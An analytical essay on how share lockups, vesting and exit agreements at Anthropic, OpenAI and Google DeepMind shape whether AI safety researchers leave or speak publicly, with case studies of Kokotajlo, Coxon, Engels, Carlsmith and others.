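Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Mint reported that staff could sell 10% at once, another 35% after the first results, and after that only through pre-arranged plans. Its account relies on Business Insider and on Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees. She said staff can set up a plan only during a five-day window around each set of quarterly results, and that companies rarely impose such plans on a whole workforce.

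The prospectus sets out a longer schedule, which Financial Express reproduced from a version that Anthropic issued before it enlarged the offering. It lists the most shares that insiders and investors could sell on each date:

- up to 316 million on the first trading day
- about 1.3 billion more in four releases, on the 27th, 48th, 62nd and 76th days after the prospectus
- up to 1.7 billion on the second full trading day after the 2026 annual results
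- up to 3 billion after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on the 180th day if that comes sooner
- further releases until the 365th day at the latest

Some press accounts tie the second window for staff share sales to Anthropic's first quarterly results, and others to its annual results. These are the same event, because the first results the company publishes after listing will cover the year to 31 December 2026. The share counts are also consistent with this. If 316 million shares are 10% of what staff and former staff hold, 35% would be about 1.1 billion, which is within the 1.7 billion due for release that day.

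Sources disagree about who the releases before then are for. Financial Express groups them with the first-day sales by staff and "certain other shareholders". But Gulf News reports that the release of 15 December is for small investors, those with less than 0.5% of the company. Both accounts describe the same release, since 15 December is 27 days after Anthropic set its price. Greenip mentions only two windows for staff, so Gulf News is probably right, and most employees gain nothing from the four releases between December and February.

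Anthropic's seven founders may transfer up to 29% of their covered shares after the first-quarter results, or on the 180th day if that is earlier, according to Financial Express. Reports that they can't sell for a year are therefore also too simple. They could also sell in the offering, where each planned to sell about 3.3 million shares, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. At $83 a share, that would have brought in roughly $275 million each.

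### What the prospectus says about unvested shares

Anthropic had granted its staff stock units that would cost $23.7 billion in future accounts, and other share awards that would cost $3.1 billion, according to prospectus figures in NDTV Profit. If the company had listed on 30 June 2026, it would have immediately recorded another $2.9 billion in costs for work staff had already done. By this measure, staff had earned only about 11% of the value of their stock units.

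The $26.8 billion is about $5 million for each of the 5,300 employees, but this understates what they would lose by quitting. Accountants generally value such awards at the share price on the day of the grant, and Anthropic's price had risen several-fold since many of the grants. The company also approved more stock units after June. It expects to spread the cost of the existing ones over a weighted average of about 2.1 years, so employees who quit after the listing would still forfeit most of them.

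Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes Class E shares, a special class for employees that carries votes on a few limited matters and has no economic rights. These shares don't increase the amount of money an employee gives up by leaving, though someone who wants to influence the company from inside might value the vote.

### OpenAI's delayed listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed draft papers for a stock market listing that it planned for that year. It now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. The company also cut the amount it hoped to raise from private investors from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Its annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast,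 according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

OpenAI staff therefore still depend on the company to arrange sales, while Anthropic staff can start selling on the open market. OpenAI's shares may also look less certain to rise than they did a year earlier, which would give its staff more reason to sell at the next chance and less reason to stay for their unvested shares.

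### Meta's offers

A competitor's offer can quickly change whether it makes financial sense to stay. In 2025 Meta offered some top researchers packages of $300 million, according to Mint. Companies usually pay such sums over several years, partly in shares, so researchers who accept have a new set of unvested shares to lose if they quit.

For a researcher with a Meta offer, the unvested shares at her current company are almost irrelevant. If she stays, her reason is something other than the money she would forfeit, such as her colleagues, her belief in the company or a hope that its shares will be worth even more. But very few people received such offers, and an offer is no use to someone who thinks the whole industry is reckless.

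Meta's offers may also have raised the cost of leaving for researchers who did not receive them. In August 2025, at the height of the competition for researchers, OpenAI gave some staff one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. Raising pay to keep staff from joining Meta also increases how much they would give up by moving to a university.

### How many people leave

In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published one of the few comparisons of retention. It estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, roughly 11% of hires leave Anthropic each year and 18% leave OpenAI. The estimates come from SignalFire's own database of career histories, which it also uses to help start-ups recruit, so it benefits from the publicity. They cover people hired when Anthropic was a small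 company, and they don't separate researchers from other staff or resignations from dismissals.

When Anthropic went public, Andrew Benson, the chief executive of Hill.com, said that few people had left, because they knew what they would miss at such a fast-growing company. 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026) relays his remarks from CNN. He gave no departure rate, and he benefits if people believe private shares are too valuable to give up, because his company tracks them and runs a marketplace for them. Hill.com also estimated that 96% of Anthropic's staff held more than $1 million in shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

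Much of that must still be unvested. Investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been at the company for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The company's headcount has doubled about every eight months since the end of 2024, so about half of its staff must have joined within the last eight, which supports his estimate.

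This growth alone makes the company's turnover look low. Suppose nobody leaves in their first year and 20% of the remaining staff leave each year after that. In a company doubling every eight or nine months, only about 37% of the staff have been there for more than a year, so the rate for the whole company would be about 7%, which an outsider might mistake for a sign of unusual loyalty.

Just before Anthropic's listing, its coding product, Claude Code, lost three senior people within two weeks, and the product's head, Cat Wu, went to OpenAI, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, published on 5 November. The listing was only a fortnight away, so they were evidently not waiting for it. The selling rules also cover former staff, so leaving early didn't stop them from selling vested shares, and OpenAI may have replaced whatever they forfeited.

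### Karpathy's explanation

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI work, has suggested that the reason few people leave Anthropic is that their shares are hard to sell. Employees may lack the cash to leave, or fear that the company will exclude them from later share sales if they do.

Many employers, by contrast, believe company-run share sales help keep staff. Wilson makes this case to human resources managers, arguing that people tire of wealth they can't spend. Javier Avalos, who runs a firm that sells data on private shares, said companies come under pressure to offer sales once employees have held vested shares for a long time. A researcher who wants a house may stay if she can sell some shares, while one who wants to quit and work for a charity may need the same sale before she can go. OpenAI's two-year wait combined an incentive to stay with the means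 to leave, since new recruits could get a large payment only if they waited long enough.

The comparison between companies gives Karpathy some support. When SignalFire published its figures, OpenAI had held several share sales and had lost more of its staff than Anthropic, which had barely begun holding sales. But the OpenAI figure also reflects the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023 and the disputes over safety that followed. Google DeepMind fits his argument less well. Its staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which they can sell on the stock market once they vest, yet they stayed about as long as Anthropic's. However, many DeepMind staff work in Britain, where employers can enforce some non-compete agreements, which helps the company keep them.

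Anthropic's April 2026 share sale also counts against the suggestion that many employees were staying only until they could get cash. Those employees should have sold as much as the company allowed, but staff as a whole sold less than that. A few dozen people could still have sold their full allowance and left without making much difference to the total.

Fast growth explains the April shortfall better. Staff who expected the price to rise had a reason to keep their vested shares and to stay for the unvested ones. Anthropic had both fast growth and illiquid shares until November 2026, which makes it hard to tell which one kept staff from leaving. Now that staff can sell, some should leave whatever the share price does if illiquidity was the reason they stayed. If the reason was growth, they should stay while the price rises and leave when it stalls.

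Belief in the company's mission is the other likely explanation. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven people founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. People who chose an employer for its principles, sometimes accepting an offer that was worth less at the start, are less likely to leave for money. They should also be quicker to leave if they decide it has abandoned those principles, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026.

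Nolan spoke to three former Anthropic employees and two other people who know the company. They described a struggle to preserve its safety culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company remained true to its vision. If people stay mainly for the mission, retention should be lower among recent recruits who joined for other reasons. But the early staff who care most about the mission also have the most valuable shares, so money would explain such a difference equally well.

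Anthropic's charity scheme mixes the two motives further. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company will add three for every one, according to Mint. An employee who pledges 10,000 shares at $83 directs about $3.3 million to charity, including $830,000 of her own. Even if she doesn't care about personal wealth, she may strongly want the share price to hold up because the causes she supports depend on it.

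On this evidence, growth in the share price probably explains more of Anthropic's low turnover than illiquidity does, and part of the low turnover results from hiring so many people so recently. Estimating how much the mission adds would require records of individual employees.

### Whether cash makes it easier to leave

The invented researcher from the first section has 30,000 vested and 18,000 unvested shares, worth $100 each. Suppose her company goes public under Anthropic's rules. She sells 10% of her vested shares on the first day and another 35% after the results, which brings in $1.35 million before tax, enough for her to live for years on a charity's salary.

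Selling also reduces her conflict of interest. If she resigns and publishes a warning that cuts the share price by 10%, she loses $165,000 on her remaining vested shares, compared with $300,000 if she had sold none. She still forfeits her unvested shares by resigning.

A rising share price can outweigh all of this. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 soon after the listing but were 45% above that price by early December, according to Hindustan Times. A 45% rise would add $810,000 to the value of her unvested shares, compared with the $300,000 she made on the first day. She would have more savings, but she would also give up more money by leaving.

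A researcher who sells shares might also spend the money in ways that tie her to the job. Mint reported that homes in San Francisco typically sold for $1.7 million in October 2026, nearly 19% more than a year earlier, and that staff may be able to borrow against their shares to buy one. Unlike a researcher who saved the money, one with such a loan needs the share price to stay up and her salary to continue.

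The 60-day wait that Anthropic's pre-arranged plans impose on many staff creates a smaller problem. An employee who has scheduled a sale of 10,000 shares worth $100 each and then learns of something alarming would lose $100,000 if she spoke out before the sale and the price fell by 10%. She has a reason to keep quiet for up to two months, and she may tell herself that she is using the time to check her facts.

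### What the months after the listing could show

On the day of the listing, The Information published Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Departures in the first few weeks can't settle this question, because staff could sell only a tenth of their shares right away. Departures after the second window after the annual results, which one market strategist expected in January 2027, will be more informative, because an early employee will by then have had the chance to sell nearly half of her shares.

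If cash frees people to leave, resignations should rise in the months after that window, mostly among staff with large vested holdings. Recent recruits have little to sell, so they make a useful comparison group. If resignations rose equally in both groups, the cause would more likely be a fall in the share price, a safety incident or a bad manager. If people leave for universities, charities or government, the cash probably allowed them to take a pay cut. Moves to OpenAI or Meta would be little evidence of whether money had been suppressing doubts.

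OpenAI could use its own records to better test whether selling shares leads people to quit. Under its two-year rule, employees who had just passed two years in October 2025 could sell up to $30 million of shares each, while those who had joined a few weeks later could sell nothing. The two groups were otherwise much alike. If more of the first group left over the next six months, the cash was probably the reason. If more of the second group stayed until the next sale and then left, that would suggest they had been waiting to sell. Companies have little reason to publish such a comparison, although they may well have made one for their own use.

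If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, outsiders will have a second chance to look for a pattern in departures. They can also compare the two companies while only one has tradable shares. OpenAI's weaker revenue and delayed listing would complicate that comparison, since staff may leave a struggling company for reasons unrelated to selling shares. New grants could also hide the effect at both companies by giving people more unvested shares just as their old ones vest. The options research found that departures rose after vesting, and AI companies have probably planned for that.

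## Researchers who gave up shares to leave or to speak

Figures on share sales and departures can't show why any one person quit, but a few researchers have publicly explained why they left a frontier AI company and what they gave up or risked by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon did so in some detail.

### Why Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job was to forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished in June 2024, he had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a person can, in about 2050. By 2024 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

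He had kept working there despite his gloomy views about the technology, so those views alone didn't make him leave. He had joined hoping that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but he came to believe that it never would. He told the New York Times that the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. For example, he said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this at the time.

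In 2023 Kokotajlo told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and wrote to his team that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He also worried that "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". The behaviour he described resembles the shared denial in Bénabou's model, though this is one departing employee's impression of his colleagues.

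Kokotajlo stayed for at least three months, and perhaps more than a year, after that conversation with Altman before he resigned, and his shares kept vesting. He may have been waiting to see whether Altman would keep his word, which is a good reason to delay, but someone putting off a painful decision would have done the same.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI paid its staff in "profit participation units", which entitled them to part of the company's future profits. Staff treated the units as shares but could turn them into cash only when the company organised a sale.

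New recruits at OpenAI signed papers that required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within sixty days or lose their equity units, including vested ones. Few of them thought much about this requirement, and even a careful reader had little reason to worry, because a general release is normally a promise not to sue. The agreement OpenAI gave people who left went much further. Piper (2024) published its terms in Vox on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Departing employees were forbidden to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

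Because of the secrecy, current staff mostly couldn't learn the real terms until they had resigned. The secrecy also meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI had no complaints or was keeping quiet because several million dollars were at stake.

Leaked documents showed that OpenAI gave at least two departing employees exit papers that expired after seven days. When one asked for another week to find a lawyer, OpenAI said it needed the signature within the seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative wrote that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. After one refused and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be ineligible for future share sales. Because he could not sell anywhere else, this would have had much the same effect as cancelling them.

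On ordinary terms, the invented researcher from the first section loses $1.8 million by resigning and another $300,000 if she then publishes a warning that cuts the share price by 10%. Under OpenAI's old terms, she would also have lost all her vested shares, worth $3 million, if she refused to sign the agreement. This raised the cost of speaking out from $300,000 to $3 million but didn't change the cost of leaving quietly. So the agreement mainly pressured former staff to keep quiet, and the only people it kept in their jobs were those who didn't want to leave unless they could say why.

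### Why he refused

Kokotajlo wrote in June 2024 that he and his wife had thought hard about the papers and decided that his freedom to speak up in the future mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he couldn't sign them because he considered the policy unethical. The company accepted his decision, and they parted ways.

He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to the NZ Herald, and said it was the vast majority of his net worth. TIME put it at about $2 million. He had written earlier on the internet forum LessWrong that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If $1.7 million was 85% of what the family had, the total was $2 million, and refusing would have left them with about $300,000.

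In the same discussion he said that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say about OpenAI, and that media attention scared him a bit. So he was prepared to give up $1.7 million to be free to make criticisms he had not yet thought of. This was reasonable given what he expected from AI over the next few years, since a lifelong ban on criticism would have covered OpenAI's future actions as well as its past ones. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he couldn't reveal secrets.

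Kokotajlo also wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Another user asked the forum to judge this, assuming he would otherwise have spent the money altruistically. Someone replied that people who have signed such agreements with a leading AI company should probably not hold leadership or policy positions in AI safety, and that Kokotajlo was well placed to do that kind of work. If that is right, refusing to sign had a career benefit that partly offset the lost money, at least for someone who wanted to work in that field.

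### Whether he lost the shares

Accounts differ on whether Kokotajlo lost his equity. Piper wrote that he "had to surrender" what would probably have become a huge sum, and *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, says his refusal cost him millions. The NZ Herald says only that he was prepared to forfeit all his equity. Two later podcast introductions, from 80,000 Hours and the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, describe him as "risking" the money.

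The dates suggest that he kept it:

- Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. Even if he left on the first of the month, his sixty days ran until 31 May.
- On 17 May, after Piper's article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement.
- On 18 May Altman apologised and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop".
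- By 22 May OpenAI was promising to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, and to tell former employees that it would not cancel their equity.

OpenAI therefore withdrew the threat before his deadline could have passed. Piper described his position on the day her article came out, when he had declined to sign and the company had only just begun to back down. He still owned the vested equity in June unless OpenAI broke its public promise. If he had valued it using the $86 billion company valuation at which investors had offered to buy staff shares a few months earlier, it would have been worth nearly $10 million at the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, ignoring dilution.

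He certainly lost his unvested equity, and would have lost it whatever he signed, but the press hardly mentioned this. He joined at some point in 2022 and had worked between 16 and 27 months when he resigned. If he had one grant that vested evenly over four years, his unvested equity was worth between $1.3 million and $3.4 million. His resignation therefore probably cost him a sum of the same order as the vested equity he became famous for risking.

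He probably kept his vested equity, but this matters little in judging his motives. He decided before anyone outside OpenAI had reported the terms, when the company was telling him in letters that he would lose the money.

### How far OpenAI's policy changed

Getahun reported in Business Insider that Altman apologised, saying the company had never used the clause and he hadn't known about it. Within days Vox published documents that made his ignorance harder to believe. Gizmodo reports that they carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's units, and these gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity and to decide who could sell. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely. But if he didn't know, OpenAI had been making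 leavers sign terms that he had missed in documents he signed himself.

OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, says the company had prevented hundreds of former employees from criticising it, and notes that few had publicly confirmed their release. Some may not have received the email releasing them, and others may have seen no reason to announce it. When Vox published its second article, OpenAI had not promised to keep inviting its critics to share sales. Former staff could take part in the large sale of October 2025, but that doesn't show whether the company treated its critics like everyone else.

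The Cognitive Revolution credits Kokotajlo's stand with prompting the change. That is plausible, because he was one of very few people who could confirm the terms without breaking them. But the company acted only after Piper had published the agreement and staff had reacted angrily, and it made further concessions after the documents leaked.

### Others who refused, signed or said nothing

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against espionage, sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and was formally warned for doing so. OpenAI later fired him over a document he had shared with outside researchers. He says the document contained nothing confidential, and that the company told him it was firing him rather than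 warning him again because of the memo. He had also declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner shortly before his vesting cliff, when he had close to $1 million of equity at stake. It offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Unlike Kokotajlo, who stood to give up equity he had already earned, Aschenbrenner turned down equity he was about to lose anyway. Employers often pay departing staff for the promises in such papers, but OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity was much more unusual. Aschenbrenner's refusal still probably cost him the whole sum, because OpenAI's later promises did not cover equity that had never vested.

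Other people's silence is harder to interpret. William Saunders, a research engineer on the same team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. In June, after OpenAI had released its former staff from the agreement, he told the New York Times that he hadn't signed up for a company that put products out first and fixed them afterwards. The agreement may have kept him quiet, but he may also have needed four months to decide what he thought, or found it easier to speak once others had.

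Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left in May. He first wrote only that he had resigned, but three days later he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He either hadn't signed, had different terms, or was willing to take the risk. Cullen O'Keefe, who left for the Institute for Law & AI, has said he was under no obligation to avoid criticising OpenAI.

OpenAI's release of former employees in May 2024 offers a rough test of how much criticism the agreement had been holding back. If money had been silencing most of the hundreds who signed it, many of them should have spoken once the threat was gone. That June, five former employees put their names to the open letter calling for a "right to warn", including Kokotajlo, who had never signed the agreement. A few others spoke to reporters. This modest number suggests that many who signed the agreement had little they wanted to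 say, but the test is weak. Former employees still depended on OpenAI to invite them to its share sales and still owed it confidentiality, and two more signed the letter anonymously.

### Jacob Coxon at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of data. According to Astera, which relayed an interview in the Wall Street Journal, he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety work. He found that work sincere, but came to believe that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated industry slowdown.

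His posts on X accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he acknowledged his resignation alone would not slow the race, and presented it as adding one more insider's voice. Mint reports that he called for companies to coordinate, and thought even a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary.

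The next day Coxon explained his finances to Axios. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two short of the six required before any shares vest. He left with no Anthropic shares, and he still owned shares in OpenAI. He was arguing that he could no longer gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their products to make them sound powerful, and he had already insisted that the fears he described were not a marketing stunt.

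Mills gives no value for the grant, but on a four-year schedule with a six-month cliff, an eighth of the shares vest when the cliff ends. Another two months would have brought him $125,000 in shares for every $1 million in the grant, three times the roughly $42,000 that vests in two ordinary months. He also resigned ten weeks before Anthropic listed at $83 a share. He could not have known the date or the price, though he presumably knew that a listing was likely.

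Coxon could have kept an eighth of his grant by waiting two more months, until November, but he acted as though taking part for that long would be worse than losing the shares. He therefore avoided the trap that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe, in which a person always plans to quit after the next payment. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, presumably with their shares vested.

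Other facts made his decision easier. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he had earned little there and had less time to form friendships. His OpenAI shares may well have been worth more than the Anthropic shares he would have received by waiting, although nobody has published a figure for either. The OpenAI shares left him with a conflict of interest. He loses money if his warnings frighten investors away from the whole industry, and he gains if talk of dangerously powerful AI excites them or if customers or investors leave Anthropic for OpenAI. This is no reason to think he was insincere, but the claim that he had no financial stake is true only of Anthropic.

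Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He worried that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China was helping people justify pressing on. He based his forecast on the incentives, on how hard the newest models are to monitor, and on recent incidents in which models had broken into real systems. Outsiders could read about most of this evidence too.

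According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct but stayed at Anthropic. Two people can agree on how dangerous the technology is and still differ on whether to quit. The difference might come from their shares or from how much good each thinks he can do inside the company, but their public statements can't show which.

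### Turning down better-paid work

Researchers can also give up money by refusing a job offer. Josh Engels left the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind in August 2026 for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and that some friends and relatives found the decision strange. He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because he saw "a terrifying chance" that AI systems would cause immense harm within five years. He wanted development to slow enough for safety research to keep up.

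Engels didn't say what the offers were worth. Either company would probably have replaced any Alphabet shares he forfeited by leaving, so his sacrifice was the difference between their pay and METR's. For a sought-after researcher, that difference could easily exceed what Coxon gave up. His sacrifice attracts less attention because he never owned the money, and most people find it easier to pass up money than to lose the same amount. Joe Benton also chose METR over better-paid work.

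Engels's reasons sound less like a protest than Coxon's. He described a job he thought mattered more, and he doesn't accuse Google of recklessness in the remarks quoted from him. He had already left when Coxon resigned, so Coxon can't have influenced his choice, although the public reaction may have encouraged him to explain it four days later.

### The cases compared

| Person, company and year | What was at stake | Sum | Exit agreement | What they said in public | Next job |
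|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Vested equity, probably kept; unvested equity, lost | About $1.7 million vested | Refused | The company would not behave responsibly as it neared AGI | Founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 (dismissed) | Unvested equity just before the cliff | Close to $1 million | Refused | OpenAI's security was poor and it punished him for warning the board | Founded an investment firm |
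| William Saunders, OpenAI, 2024 | Not known | Not known | Not known | "No comment" in February, criticism in June | Not known |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Safety had come second to products | Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Unvested shares, two months before the cliff; kept his OpenAI shares | Not published | Not known | Both companies were gambling with people's lives | Not known |
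| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Offers from two rivals | Not published | Not known | AI development should slow down | METR |
| Joe Benton, 2026 | Better-paid work | Not published | Not known | Not known | METR |

Only two of the seven rows contain a sum, and both sums come from the person who gave up the money or risked losing it. Kokotajlo's figure is better supported, because he gave consistent figures on different occasions and OpenAI's documents confirm the threat. Aschenbrenner's story is based almost entirely on his own account.

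### What a sacrifice tells an outsider

Economists call an action a costly signal when people who don't mean it would lose too much by taking it. In the earlier inequality, a sincere person quits if p × H + A is greater than C, the cost of leaving. A person who cares only about approval quits if A, the value of that approval, is greater than C. When C is greater than A but less than p × H + A, only the sincere person quits, so a resignation is evidence of sincerity.

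Kokotajlo is unlikely to have acted for the publicity, since he expected to lose 85% of his family's wealth and said in a forum comment that publicity scared him. Coxon's case is less clear. His announcement had over 115 million views when Mills wrote, and some people would value that attention highly. But by waiting two months he could have kept an eighth of his shares and still had much of that attention.

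Giving up a given sum also reveals more about someone who has little else. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about equally. On that assumption, losing $1.7 million out of $2 million, as Kokotajlo offered to do, hurts as much as halving one's wealth 2.7 times. Someone with $10 million who gives up the same $1.7 million loses about a quarter of a halving, roughly a tenth as much. For the same reason, Coxon's sacrifice can't be measured without knowing what his OpenAI shares were worth.

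Suppose an outsider thinks a departing critic is equally likely to be sincere or seeking attention, and that one in ten sincere people would give up $1.7 million to speak, compared with one in a hundred attention-seekers. If the critic gives up the money, the chance that he is sincere rises from 50% to about 91%. But even proof that he was sincere would be much weaker evidence that he was right.

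The outsider also wants to know whether the company is reckless, and again starts by thinking it 50% likely. Sincere people resign from careful companies too, because they disagree about what counts as careful and some fear the technology no matter who builds it. If three researchers in a hundred would resign in protest from a reckless company, and two in a hundred from a careful one, a resignation should raise the outsider's estimate only from 50% to 60%. These figures are invented, but this second estimate will usually move much less than the first. A second resignation from the same company would raise it further, provided that person had reached the conclusion independently.

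An outsider learns more from what the person saw. Kokotajlo identified a specific test in a specific country, so Microsoft could deny the claim and reporters could investigate it. His belief that OpenAI had invested less in safety than he expected also came from working there. Coxon's statement that he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic is, if anything, mild evidence in the company's favour, and it is more believable because he was criticising the company at the time. His case for alarm depends on arguments about competition that a reader can assess without knowing what he gave up.

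The sacrifice can also affect what a person believes afterwards. Someone who has given up a lot of money to leave or criticise a company will find it painful to conclude that the company was fairly careful after all. Hirschman's emigrants felt a similar need to approve of the country they had given up so much to reach. Kokotajlo's admission that he didn't know whether it was worth it suggests that he resisted this need at first. But he now runs an organisation that forecasts the dangers of AI, and 80,000 Hours says that around a million people visited its best-known scenario in the first few weeks. He would have a lot to lose by changing his mind, just as his former colleagues would.

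### The people who don't appear

Everyone in the table left or lost their job, so they are a poor guide to how money affects researchers in general. In a hypothetical group of a hundred researchers with the same doubts about their employer, fifty would forfeit $1 million by leaving, and ten of them leave. The other fifty would forfeit $10 million, and two of them leave. All twelve leavers could truthfully tell a journalist that money didn't stop them. But if the second group had stood to lose only $1 million each, ten of them would presumably have left too, so the larger sum kept eight people in their jobs, and interviews with leavers would miss them.

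Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement kept still more people out of view. A researcher could give up her unvested shares to resign over safety, then sign away her right to say so in order to keep her vested ones. Her departure would look like any other job change. The known refusers at OpenAI are therefore the few who gave up their unvested shares and also risked their vested ones by not signing.

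People whose judgment the money has distorted are missing from these cases for a different reason. If a researcher's shares lowered her estimate of the danger before she considered resigning, she has no doubts or sacrifice to describe. Such cases can show that money put pressure on a decision, because the person remembers weighing it, but they can hardly ever show that it biased someone's judgment.

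Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Kokotajlo knew the people involved, but by then he was also a prominent critic of the company. If his estimate is right, unvested shares in a fast-growing company did not keep together a group that cared about safety and had lost trust in its leaders. However, OpenAI had disbanded the superalignment team during those months, so some of them had lost the work they came to do. Others went to rivals that could replace their shares, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic.

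More than half of that group stayed. Some probably thought OpenAI was behaving well enough, some thought they could improve it, and some were waiting for their shares to vest. They had seen the same events as the people who left, so comparing the two groups' reasons and unvested shares would show much more about the effect of money than studying further resignations alone.

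## What researchers say about the effect on their own judgment

Most of the researchers who have described how money, colleagues or love of the work distorted their judgment did so after leaving. Two exceptions are Joe Carlsmith and Drake Thomas, who discussed their Anthropic shares online while they worked there or were about to start.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to take the shares

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He had worked for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly on the dangers of advanced AI. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could help bring that about. He joined because he thought he might do more good there than elsewhere.

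Carlsmith listed several ways the job could distort his views. He might come to rely on the salary, and owning shares might make him less inclined to push for anything that hurt the company commercially. He also worried about working in something close to an echo chamber, because he thinks people easily absorb the opinions around them.

He took some precautions. He would try to live so that he could comfortably leave, or see Anthropic's shares and his other AI investments lose value. He had already published his main views, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with his colleagues. He also agreed with Anthropic in advance that it would need to approve only what he wrote about his work there. He could write freely about everything else as long as he spoke for himself, though he would keep its communications staff informed about his AI writing.

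Living within his means protects Carlsmith mainly from pressure. Publishing his views beforehand protects him better against bias, because anyone can compare them with what he says in three years. But he declined to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', since he might learn from them. If his views do move, the comparison won't show whether he learned something or was biased.

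In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking shares at all. The commenter argued that a person who evaluates Claude's character should make sure he won't lose a fortune if he concludes that further training or release is unsafe. The commenter is probably Adam Scholl, because Carlsmith addressed his reply to "Adam" and Scholl had asked Holden Karnofsky, another prominent figure in AI safety, almost the same question in 2024.

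Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and described two forms of it. Shares can bias a safety evaluation, or they can give someone who sees the facts clearly a personal interest that differs from the world's. He thought refusing the shares would go a long way towards removing both problems, though a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

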